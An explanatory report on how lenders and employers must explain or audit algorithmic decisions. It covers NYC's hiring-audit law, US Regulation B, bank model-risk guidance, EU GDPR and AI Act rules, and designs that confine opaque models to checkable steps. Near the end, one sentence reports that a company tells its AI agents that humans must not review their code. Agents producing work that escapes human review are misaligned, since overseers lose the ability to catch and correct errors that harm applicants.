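*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, as the first law in the world to require firms to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race every year. They must also publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its published ratio is 0.70.

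Employers also have much freedom to decide whether the law covers them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that says its managers treat the score as one factor among several may be exempt, and outsiders can't easily check that claim. *Null Compliance* found only 13 distinct audit reports, and its title refers to the fact that a missing audit doesn't prove an employer broke the law.

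By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Not all of that software would fall under the law. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Many of the published ratios are also unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and rejects another 25 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 25 were women, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 125 = 0.36 and the ratio would fall to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues did this worst-case calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the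 ratios could have been below 0.8. If those applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure was 28%.

Some audits had little to do with the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. It also allows invented test data when real data are scarce, and one auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. For tools that score people, auditors report how many in each group score above the median, which reveals little about an employer that interviews only the top 5%.

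In the latest official review, in December 2025, New York State's Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. That department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools.

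Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, under a commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. Its early priorities include algorithmic decisions, prices and subscriptions, but WilmerHale mentions hiring tools only in a list of things for companies to check.

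The law's record is poor evidence against audits in general, because the law requires only the weakest kind. Auditors can satisfy it with a table of selection rates, and hardly anyone checked the tables in the law's first two years. Better enforcement would produce more and better tables, but an applicant still couldn't learn from them why a tool had rejected her.

### When secrecy is a choice

Firms withhold much information that auditors could understand, such as which outcome a model predicts and how often it is wrong. They usually give one of two reasons, and both can be good.

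Trade secrecy is one reason to withhold a formula from outsiders. Suppose a supplier spends three years and £5 million developing a credit score. If it must publish the formula, a rival can copy it within a week and charge less, because it has no development costs to recover. Suppliers who expect this won't develop better scores, and lenders and applicants will be left with worse ones.

The other is gaming. The woman who scored 49 points could borrow a month's income from her sister, apply the next day, collect 5 points for her savings and then give the money back. She would get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it. If thousands of people did this, the lender would have to drop the savings line, and people with real savings would lose their points. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about tax audits and airport searches, where publishing the selection rules would help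 the people the rules are meant to catch.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that these dangers exist but think firms exaggerate them. They argue that disclosure causes serious gaming only when four conditions all hold: the score is an imperfect measure of what the lender cares about, applicants can change the things it measures, they can do so with little effort or expense, and the changes improve their scores without making them better borrowers.

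The savings line meets all four conditions. The line about court judgments doesn't, because applicants can't erase their past judgments. The line about debt doesn't either, because people who pay off debts really become safer borrowers. The lender could publish those two lines without much risk. It could also repair the savings line by using average savings over six months, since few people could borrow money from a sister for that long.

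Cofone and Strandburg also doubt that trade secrecy works well for scores like these. Competitors can normally take a product apart or invent something like it, and the time this takes roughly matches what the inventor spent. But a lender's decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants, and only the lender knows who repaid, so its score may stay secret for a very long time even if it was cheap to make. Where secrecy is justified, the lender can still show the details in confidence to an auditor, or to a regulator or court, as a 2025 ruling by the European Union's highest court provides.

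Cofone and Strandburg argue mainly from incentives. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on behalf of others, knows more than they do and wants something different. Cofone and Strandburg treat lenders and employers as partly agents of the public, because the law makes them responsible for public aims such as avoiding discrimination. If a lender wrongly refuses a good applicant, it loses perhaps £800 in profit, while the applicant may lose the chance to start a business. Disclosure also exposes the lender to lawsuits and bad publicity, while most of the benefits go to others. The lender therefore has a motive to spend too little on making good decisions and then to call the details a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg don't measure how often firms do this, but the motive is a good reason not to let firms decide what to disclose.

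### Using error patterns to decide what to disclose

Cofone and Strandburg would make firms routinely publish their decisions and error rates for each group. Competitors can't copy a model from these figures, and applicants can't use them to cheat. A model with a tolerable-looking overall error rate of 10% could be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another that makes up just over a fifth of applicants.

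The kind of error matters too. COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants wouldn't.

A suspicious pattern would create a presumption that the firm should disclose more. If the firm couldn't rebut this by justifying the pattern, it would have to disclose more in stages, perhaps starting with its data sources and the outcome it predicts, and later showing the model to an independent auditor.

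The error rates would also help regulators judge a firm's excuses for secrecy. A very inaccurate score contains little worth stealing, and gaming can hardly make it worse. A very accurate one is usually hard to game but may deserve protection from copying. Scores between these extremes are harder to judge, and Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret score that people could game is sometimes the best available. But they are suspicious when a firm that already approves many undeserving people says it fears gaming, since gaming would only add to a kind of error the firm seems willing to tolerate.

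Unequal error rates don't always mean a firm has done something wrong. Suppose a score sorts people into two bands, and the lender approves only the safer one. In both groups, 2% of people in the safer band would default, and 20% in the riskier band. If 90% of group A but only 60% of group B are in the safer band, the lender will refuse about 8% of the people in group A who would have repaid and about 35% of those in group B, even though the score is equally accurate about the risk in each band for both groups. An auditor could still ask whether better data would identify the 80% of people in the riskier band who would repay.

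A lender's records don't show which refused applicants would have repaid, so Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating errors by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. If a firm produces no estimate, they would treat that as a warning in itself and compare decisions between groups instead. Scrutiny of a lender would therefore often start from a gap in approval rates, which can have as many innocent causes as the gap in the hiring example. Such a gap justifies asking the lender for an explanation, but it would be a bad basis for a fine.

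### When the lender lacks the evidence itself

A lender may be unable to explain a decision it made with a bought system. Piernot observes that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. The software vendor may know which instructions the model received, the model's developer may know which version was running, and the cloud provider may have other records. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so a system the lender tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

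The lender has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It can ask the supplier to identify the model's version with every answer, announce changes in advance, keep old versions for as long as applicants can complain, and let an independent auditor inspect the system. Cofone and Strandburg propose that regulators require developers to supply error rates before anyone can deploy their systems. A small lender dealing with a very large supplier would probably need the regulators' help.

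The lender can keep its own copy of everything it sends and receives, including the instructions and documents, without the supplier's cooperation. It can also resubmit the same 200 old applications every week and look for changes in the answers. With a language model, it would have to run each application many times to distinguish an update from ordinary random variation. But suppose an applicant assessed in spring complains in autumn, and the supplier has since deleted the version that assessed her. The lender can show her the model's answer, but it cannot find out whether the answer would have been different if she were a man.

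## What the law asks a business to explain

A lender may have a legal duty to explain a decision even if it can't reconstruct it. The required explanation depends on where the applicant lives. American credit law requires reasons for the individual refusal, while European data-protection law requires an account of the procedure behind the decision. Bank supervisors mostly want evidence that the model works, and a new Colorado law requires lenders to show people their own data.

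Suppose the woman who scored 49 points applies in each of these places, sometimes to a lender that uses the twelve-line table and sometimes to one that uses the 600 trees, and both lenders refuse her. The lender with the trees would refuse her if it earned only £300 on a repaid loan.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Telling the woman only that she didn't reach a qualifying score, or that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards, is insufficient.

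The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. Under *Comment for 1002.9* in that commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't omit any principal reason. This comes close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful.

The letter can be very short, though. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with her credit. The woman might receive a letter listing only "missed payments" and "debt payments". She could use it to dispute the missed payment, but she wouldn't learn that she was one point short, or that the lender gives more points to people whose debt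 payments are under a fifth of their income.

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose the averages look like this:

| Factor | Her points | Average of narrow passes | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
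|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 8 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Debt payments | 9 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Savings | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the lender gives two reasons, it will name missed payments and savings under one method, and missed payments and debt payments under the other. Both letters comply with the law. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either. This test is generous, because the two approved methods can produce different reasons.

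Both methods suit a points table, because each factor has its own points. The 600 trees have no such points, so the lender must first use a tool such as SHAP to divide the score among the factors. If the lender then cites late payments to an applicant who was refused for combining a short credit history with heavy use of credit, its letter is inaccurate and omits the principal reasons. This is true even if the same tool produced accurate reasons for most other applicants.

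The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgement. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed the scoring but a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score was inconclusive and the officer refused her, the reasons must come from both.

These rules apply less clearly to a language model. Suppose a model summarises the woman's bank statements and describes her income as unsteady, and an officer who has read only the summary refuses her. "Unsteady income" accurately describes what the officer considered. But the model might have described her income more favourably if her note had been more formal. It is hard to say whether the tone of her note is then a factor the lender "actually considered", and the commentary has no similar example.

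### What the withdrawn circulars changed

The CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders can't rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if the reasons on it aren't the real ones. The law firm Covington objected in *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) that the later circular conflicted with existing law and that the bureau had issued it without consulting the public.

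The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, which remain in force. The circulars were policy statements for the authorities that enforce the law. A lender that answered "our model is too complex to explain" would still be failing to give a principal reason.

The withdrawal may have more effect on enforcement. Lenders don't always comply without pressure. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, describes examinations of car lenders that used AI scoring models, some with more than a thousand variables. The examiners found that these lenders hadn't done enough to make sure they chose the reasons in their notices properly.

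A trade article, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), suggests that the bureau has since restored its old position. It describes a "Circular 2026-03" of May 5, 2026, under which lenders that use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. But the CFPB's *Regulations and policy*, which lists the bureau's recent actions, doesn't mention such a circular. The supposed circular also closely resembles Circular 2022-03, so Liput may have confused the two. A lender shouldn't cite the 2026 circular without finding the original, but it has the same duty under Regulation B either way.

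The bureau changed Regulation B in 2026, but not the rules on refusal letters. In April it removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if nobody intended that. The change took effect on July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued over the changes in October.

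This change matters particularly for opaque models, which can penalise a group without anyone intending it. A lender can still compare refusal rates, but the bureau no longer thinks an unintended gap breaks this law. In May the bureau also stopped requiring lenders to report why they refuse small businesses, so outsiders will find it harder to spot patterns in the reasons.

### Evidence for bank supervisors

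Bank supervisors care about the model as a whole because a bad one can lose a bank a lot of money. In April 2026, the three federal agencies that supervise American banks replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies want banks to check a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and data. They accept that for some models, using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind it. They also want outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. A bank could do all this for the 600 trees by comparing them with the twelve-line table and with actual defaults, even if nobody could read the trees.

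When a bank buys a model, the agencies still expect it to understand the model's design, data and performance, even if the supplier withholds the code. This understanding is harder to gain from benchmarks alone, and few UK firms claim deep knowledge of the systems they buy.

The guidance excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The twelve-line table is probably excluded if a credit committee chose the points by judgement, but probably included if a program fitted the same points to 200,000 past loans. The exclusion gives banks a small incentive to use handwritten rules, which need less validation. But it depends on how people made the rules, not on whether anyone understands them, so the guidance would also exclude the 5,000 interacting rules and software like Knight Capital's.

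The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". So a language model that judges whether an applicant's income is steady falls outside the guidance, while the trees, which people understand much better, fall inside it. This is no reason to prefer the language model, because the agencies still expect a bank's own risk management to determine what controls such systems need. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that regulators were right to remove a framework that didn't fit these systems but took a risk by not replacing it.

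One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), filled part of the gap in November with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). It mainly covers generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions. Examiners may classify a system's risk by the harm it could do, how autonomous it is and how closely people oversee it. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. By this logic, a lender's opaque agent would get light scrutiny if it only summarised files and much more if it could refuse applicants.

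Explainability is one of many factors in the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC)'s framework for supervising banks' use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI.) The OCC acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but says that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations.

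Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complains that the OCC's AI framework for banks doesn't address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Regulation B already requires banks to give those people reasons, but banks will take that duty less seriously if examiners don't check whether the reasons are true.

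Neither document is binding. The agencies write that banks won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the April guidance, but the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The lack of binding force may matter little in practice, since banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder (2026) in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

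The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the April guidance, also rescinded the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models. It said the agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI "in the near future", so more guidance may follow. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described this request as planned, and the agencies don't appear to have issued it by early December.

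Canada's approach is broader. Guideline E-23, from the federal bank supervisor, takes effect in May 2027 and defines models to include AI and machine-learning methods, with no exception for generative AI. Canadian banks will therefore have to rate, validate and monitor their language models under the same guideline as their scoring models. Like the American guidance, E-23 is about managing the institution's risk, so it does not require banks to send refused applicants a letter.

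### The procedure actually applied in the European Union

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm, had assessed her credit standing as too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the automated decision. The court that had to enforce this finding didn't know what the firm had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

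The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, says that the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual does.

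This goes further than Regulation B, which doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted. With the twelve-line table, a European lender could comply in a paragraph. It would tell the woman that it awards points for nine facts about an application and approves people with at least 50 points, list her points, and add that lower debt payments would have brought her to 58. Sending her all 600 trees instead would explain far less about the decision, even though it would disclose far more information.

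A lender using the trees would have to write something else. It could list the data it used and tell the man who owed £15,000 that he would have been approved with £4,000 less debt. That statement is true, and he can act on it. But it only describes how the model responds to one change in one file. This may not count as describing the principles the model applied, and the trees may not have any principles short enough to state in a letter.

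Firms can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming trade secrecy. If Dun & Bradstreet thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data-protection authority, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. National laws can't automatically exclude the customer's right of access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only when a decision with serious effects is based solely on automated processing. A firm could try to avoid them by having an employee approve each result, but in 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on the score.

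Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these mixed cases. It gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, if it significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list, as are many hiring systems. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The woman could therefore ask whether the score or an officer decided her case, which she couldn't learn from her points or a counterfactual.

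Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, so a lender should check the current timetable before assuming that Article 86 does or doesn't bind it.

### The applicant's data in Colorado

Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. The state has already adopted rules under the law. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that these rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, so a model that picks which struggling borrowers to phone may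 be covered.

Showing people their data can reveal errors that a list of reasons would hide. One applicant's data, for example, would include the misreported credit-use figure that Shapley's rule left out of the notice.

A full list of the data would fit on a page for the twelve-line table, but for the trees it would run to a few hundred facts, and the applicant wouldn't know which ones mattered. A refused applicant will probably want both the data and the reasons, and a lender in Colorado will have to supply the reasons anyway under federal law.

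### Whether a post-hoc explanation is enough

None of these rules bans a model that nobody can read. They do make such a model harder to use, to different degrees:

| Rule | What the lender must provide | The difficulty with the 600 trees |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Accurate principal reasons | Finding the true reasons for each applicant |
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Evidence of sound design and good results, though not as a binding duty | Little, since tests of results don't require reading the model |
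| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Risk ratings, validation and monitoring | Probably more checks for a more complex model |
| EU GDPR | An intelligible account of the procedure and of how it used her data | Stating principles that the trees really follow |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Identifying the main elements |
| Colorado's AI law | The data, and a chance to correct it | A very long list |

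The rules that protect applicants require a true explanation but don't specify how to produce one. A lender can argue that it may therefore use SHAP or counterfactuals. Regulation B permits various methods of choosing reasons, and the CJEU suggested telling people how the result would have changed with different data.

The argument against post-hoc explanations is that they can give an applicant the wrong reasons for a lender's decision. In a footnote to its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that these explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. That problem remains, although the CFPB has since withdrawn the circular.

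Some researchers doubt that technical explanations can meet the European standard either. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post about recent papers, mentions a Polish legal scholar who calls such explanations a "regulatory fiction" and three German researchers who found that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. The second finding is less damaging than it sounds, because the woman only needs her explanation to help her look for a mistake by the lender, not prove one. A true statement about which facts counted can be enough for that.

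A sensible reading is that a post-hoc explanation satisfies these rules when it is true of the individual applicant, and that the lender bears the risk when it isn't. The *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), from the American research organisation FinRegLab, accordingly includes checking that an explanation technique is reliable in the context where the lender uses it. Rerunning the model on each applicant's file with the named factors changed would also give the lender direct evidence to show an examiner or a court.

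The applicant can't do this check herself. Better Markets wants independent audits of lending models as well as a guaranteed explanation for every refusal. The two belong together because a letter that gives "debt payments" as the reason looks the same whether that is true or false, and only someone who can run the model can tell.

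## Building a readable procedure out of opaque models

A lender that can't be sure why its model rejected an applicant could stop using the model to reject applicants. It can instead use an opaque model to write the rules, do small tasks within a fixed procedure, or handle only the cases that readable rules can't settle.

The case of one applicant, a nurse who wants to borrow £8,000, will show how these designs differ. He earns £2,000 every four weeks and pays £420 a month towards his debts. He has never missed a payment, his oldest account is four years old, he has worked at the same hospital for three years, and he has no savings. He is paid thirteen times a year, so he earns £26,000, or £2,167 a month, and his debts take 19.4% of his income. On the twelve-line table he scores 20, 18, 6 and 10 points, and his total of 54 should get him the loan. But if the lender treats his £2,000 as a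 month's pay, his debts appear to take 21% of it. He then gets 9 points for them instead of 18, and the lender refuses him with a total of 45.

### When the model writes the rules

In this design, a language model writes code, people review it, and ordinary software applies it to applicants. The model never processes applications. Nobody needs to know how the model produced the code, because reviewers can judge the code directly, as they would a new employee's work.

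Suppose one line of the code treats the amount on the latest payslip as the applicant's monthly income. When the nurse complains, a programmer can run his file through the code line by line and find the mistake within minutes. The fix is to multiply the amount by 13 and divide by 12 whenever a payslip covers four weeks.

This repair also affects other parts of the table that use income. Someone on the nurse's pay who wants to borrow £6,200 will gain 10 points, because the loan is now less than a quarter of their annual income. Someone on the same pay with £2,100 in savings will lose 5 points, because that is no longer a full month's income. The lender can find all such people in advance by running the old and new code on last year's applications and listing every decision that differs.

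Reviewers could easily have missed the original mistake, because the latest payslip looks like a sensible measure of monthly income to anyone paid monthly. The lender would have been more likely to catch it by running the code on invented applicants, some of them paid weekly or every four weeks.

### When the model does small jobs

In a fixed workflow, people choose the steps and their order. A model does only the steps that ordinary software can't do well, and somebody can check each of its answers. For example, the lender could use a language model to read the amount paid and the length of the pay period from a payslip. Software would then calculate monthly income and apply the table.

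This time the software converts four-weekly pay correctly, but the model has misread "Period 9" on the nurse's payslip as the ninth month. The lender's log shows the model's answer, "monthly", next to a payslip that covers 28 days, so a clerk who knows nothing about AI can spot the mistake.

The lender could instead ask the model for the first and last dates of the period and let software count the days. But new instructions might change how the model reads other payslips, and nobody can predict which ones. The lender would have to test the new instructions on, say, 500 payslips for which staff have already recorded the right answers. It could also leave the model unchanged and add a check against the bank statements, which show a deposit from the hospital every 28 days. This check would send a few more files to a clerk. Either repair can change only the lines of the table that use income,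 because income is all the model supplies.

Small steps also expose the model to less information that could bias it. A model that sees only a payslip with the name covered is much less likely to react to an applicant's religion or writing style.

### When the model gets only the hard cases

The lender can also use its table to decide the clear cases and refer the rest to a stronger model or a person, as in the kidney study. For example, it could approve everyone with at least 60 points, refuse everyone with fewer than 40, and use the 600 trees for the rest, refusing anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 11.8%.

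The lender now has the nurse's correct income, so he scores 54 points and his application goes to the trees. They estimate his risk at 14%, and the lender refuses him. The log shows that the trees determined the decision, but staff can't find the reason by reading them, so they rerun his file with changed facts. When they replace his thirteen deposits with twelve equal ones with the same total, the estimate falls to 8%. The trees had apparently treated his income as irregular because one month contained two paydays.

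If the lender retrains the trees, the scores of everyone in the middle group may change. If it instead sends people who are paid every four weeks to a loan officer, the change affects only them. Neither repair affects the applicants whose cases the lender decides using only the table, who might be 70% of the total.

Loan officers cost money, though. If officers spent half an hour on each of the other 30% of the 30,000 applications, the lender would need 4,500 hours of their time a year, or nearly three full-time officers. The lender would be tempted to shrink the middle group, and would then refuse more people using the table alone, without an officer's review.

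Referral also doesn't help people whom the table misjudges badly. Someone who deserves 44 points but loses 9 because of the payslip mistake drops to 35, and the lender refuses them outright. Officers could re-examine a random sample of clear refusals to look for such mistakes. If 2% of those refusals were wrong, a sample of 200 would include at least one wrong refusal about 98% of the time.

### Conjecture's version

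Conjecture, Leahy and Alfour's company, tried to build products around similar ideas. In its original proposal, it used "Magic" to mean computation that works without anybody understanding how. The company accepted that useful systems need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and keep track of where they used it. It compared this to Rust, a programming language in which programmers must mark any section of code that lacks the usual memory protections. The lender could similarly list every step that uses a model, what that step can affect and how staff can check it.

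Conjecture wanted AI to solve problems the way people do, so that it would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". In *cognitive emulation*, a page aimed partly at businesses, Conjecture promised workflows that users could read, edit and correct. By early 2024, according to its *2 Years*, the company had fully committed to this approach, which meant breaking mental tasks into basic building blocks.

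Leahy and Alfour later described building blocks called tactics. A tactic is a short program, sometimes a single line, that can use a language model to do one small job. The company's Tactics platform let other programs call each tactic. The lender could have one tactic that reads a payslip, another that reads a bank statement, and a third that calls both and compares the results.

Leahy and Alfour also designed a programming language, CTAC, for tactics. They took inspiration from a language for writing mathematical proofs, which has a command that tries a step and undoes everything if the step fails. They wanted CTAC to make similar controls easy to write, including one that checks the latest steps and stops for a person if something seems wrong.

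They also wanted AI to store what it learns as code. Their example is Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing small programs, called skills, and building new skills from earlier ones. People could read the skills, whereas training would have spread the same lessons across a network's weights. But the collection became messy, with skills such as "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2" alongside sensible ones such as "craftChest". If the lender's model wrote a new program for every odd payslip, the lender might end up with programs like "readNursePayslipV2" and eventually with something like the 5,000 interacting rules.

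To prevent this, Leahy and Alfour wanted people to be able to step in at three points. Before the code runs, staff can read it and ask what happens to people without monthly salaries. While it runs, software can pause a case if the calculated income doesn't match the bank deposits. Afterwards, staff can trace what happened in a disputed case. Leahy and Alfour also wanted to measure how tangled the code was becoming, and eventually to use AI reviewers.

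They accepted that some tasks, such as those that must be done very quickly or that depend on style, don't fit into small written steps. For these, they hoped to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time and check what else each lesson changed. They called this research highly speculative.

Conjecture did not develop the products very far. In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour described CTAC as an early proof of concept. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. Companies close for many reasons, so this is weak evidence against the design. But Conjecture had admitted from the start that its path would be slower than building black boxes, a serious disadvantage for a small company in a fast-moving market.

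### What businesses have built

Many businesses have adopted fixed workflows without Conjecture's tools. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 AI agents that were in use or on trial, and surveyed practitioners about 86 such systems. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had set the sequence of steps in advance. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

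One of the 20 systems helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but the agent decides how to carry out each step. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment with strict checks on its output.

The insurance team also refers hard cases to people. A second language model rates its confidence in each answer, and experts check the doubtful answers and a random sample of the rest. The lender's points table would make referrals more predictable, because staff can work out in advance which cases it will pass on.

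Pan and colleagues conclude that the teams deliberately traded some capability for control. Research prototypes in the survey took many more steps than agents in use, so some firms probably restricted their agents before releasing them. But the study didn't compare the accuracy or cost of fixed workflows and freer agents on the same job. It also left out abandoned projects, so it can't show whether freer agents failed more often or whether firms were just cautious.

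The researchers finished collecting data in November 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. UK financial firms still seemed cautious in 2026, when hardly any in the Bank of England's survey had agents with broad autonomy. A lender that wants better evidence could give a workflow and an autonomous agent the same 500 closed files and compare their errors and costs. It should run each file several times, because an agent may take different steps each time.

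### Whether reviewers can keep up

If a model writes the lender's rules, someone has to read them, and AI can write code much faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. It reached the target by April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes. By then the company had 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

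| Share of code changes with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comments | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, engineers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that the measures miss many defects, as well as code that is becoming harder to maintain.

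The result should reassure a software company more than a lender. Engineers reverse a change when someone notices that it broke something. Code that underestimates the nurse's income runs without crashes or error messages, but it leads the lender to refuse people who would have repaid, and the lender never finds out about these mistakes.

Reviewers elsewhere are also writing fewer comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code changes at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. The researchers could count only traceable uses of AI, so some of the others were probably AI-assisted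 too.

AI reviewers may not solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI to review code didn't find it easier to keep up, although developers did say it improved quality and speed. One company, StrongDM, goes further and tells its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

A lender can avoid most of this pressure because it doesn't need thousands of new lending rules a year. It can adopt rules only as fast as its staff can study them. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. The lender might exempt changes to the layout of its letters, but nothing that can alter a score.

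### Opaque steps and bad combinations

A fixed workflow built from several small black boxes is an improvement on one large one if people can check each answer without knowing how the model produced it. They can check the amount a model reads from a payslip, but not its judgment of whether an applicant's income "looks steady". The lender could instead have the model list the last six months' pay and let software apply a written definition of steady income.

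Small error rates also add up. If each step is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, a three-step workflow will be free of errors 91% of the time, and a ten-step one only 74% of the time. This is a good reason to have a person check the work every few steps.

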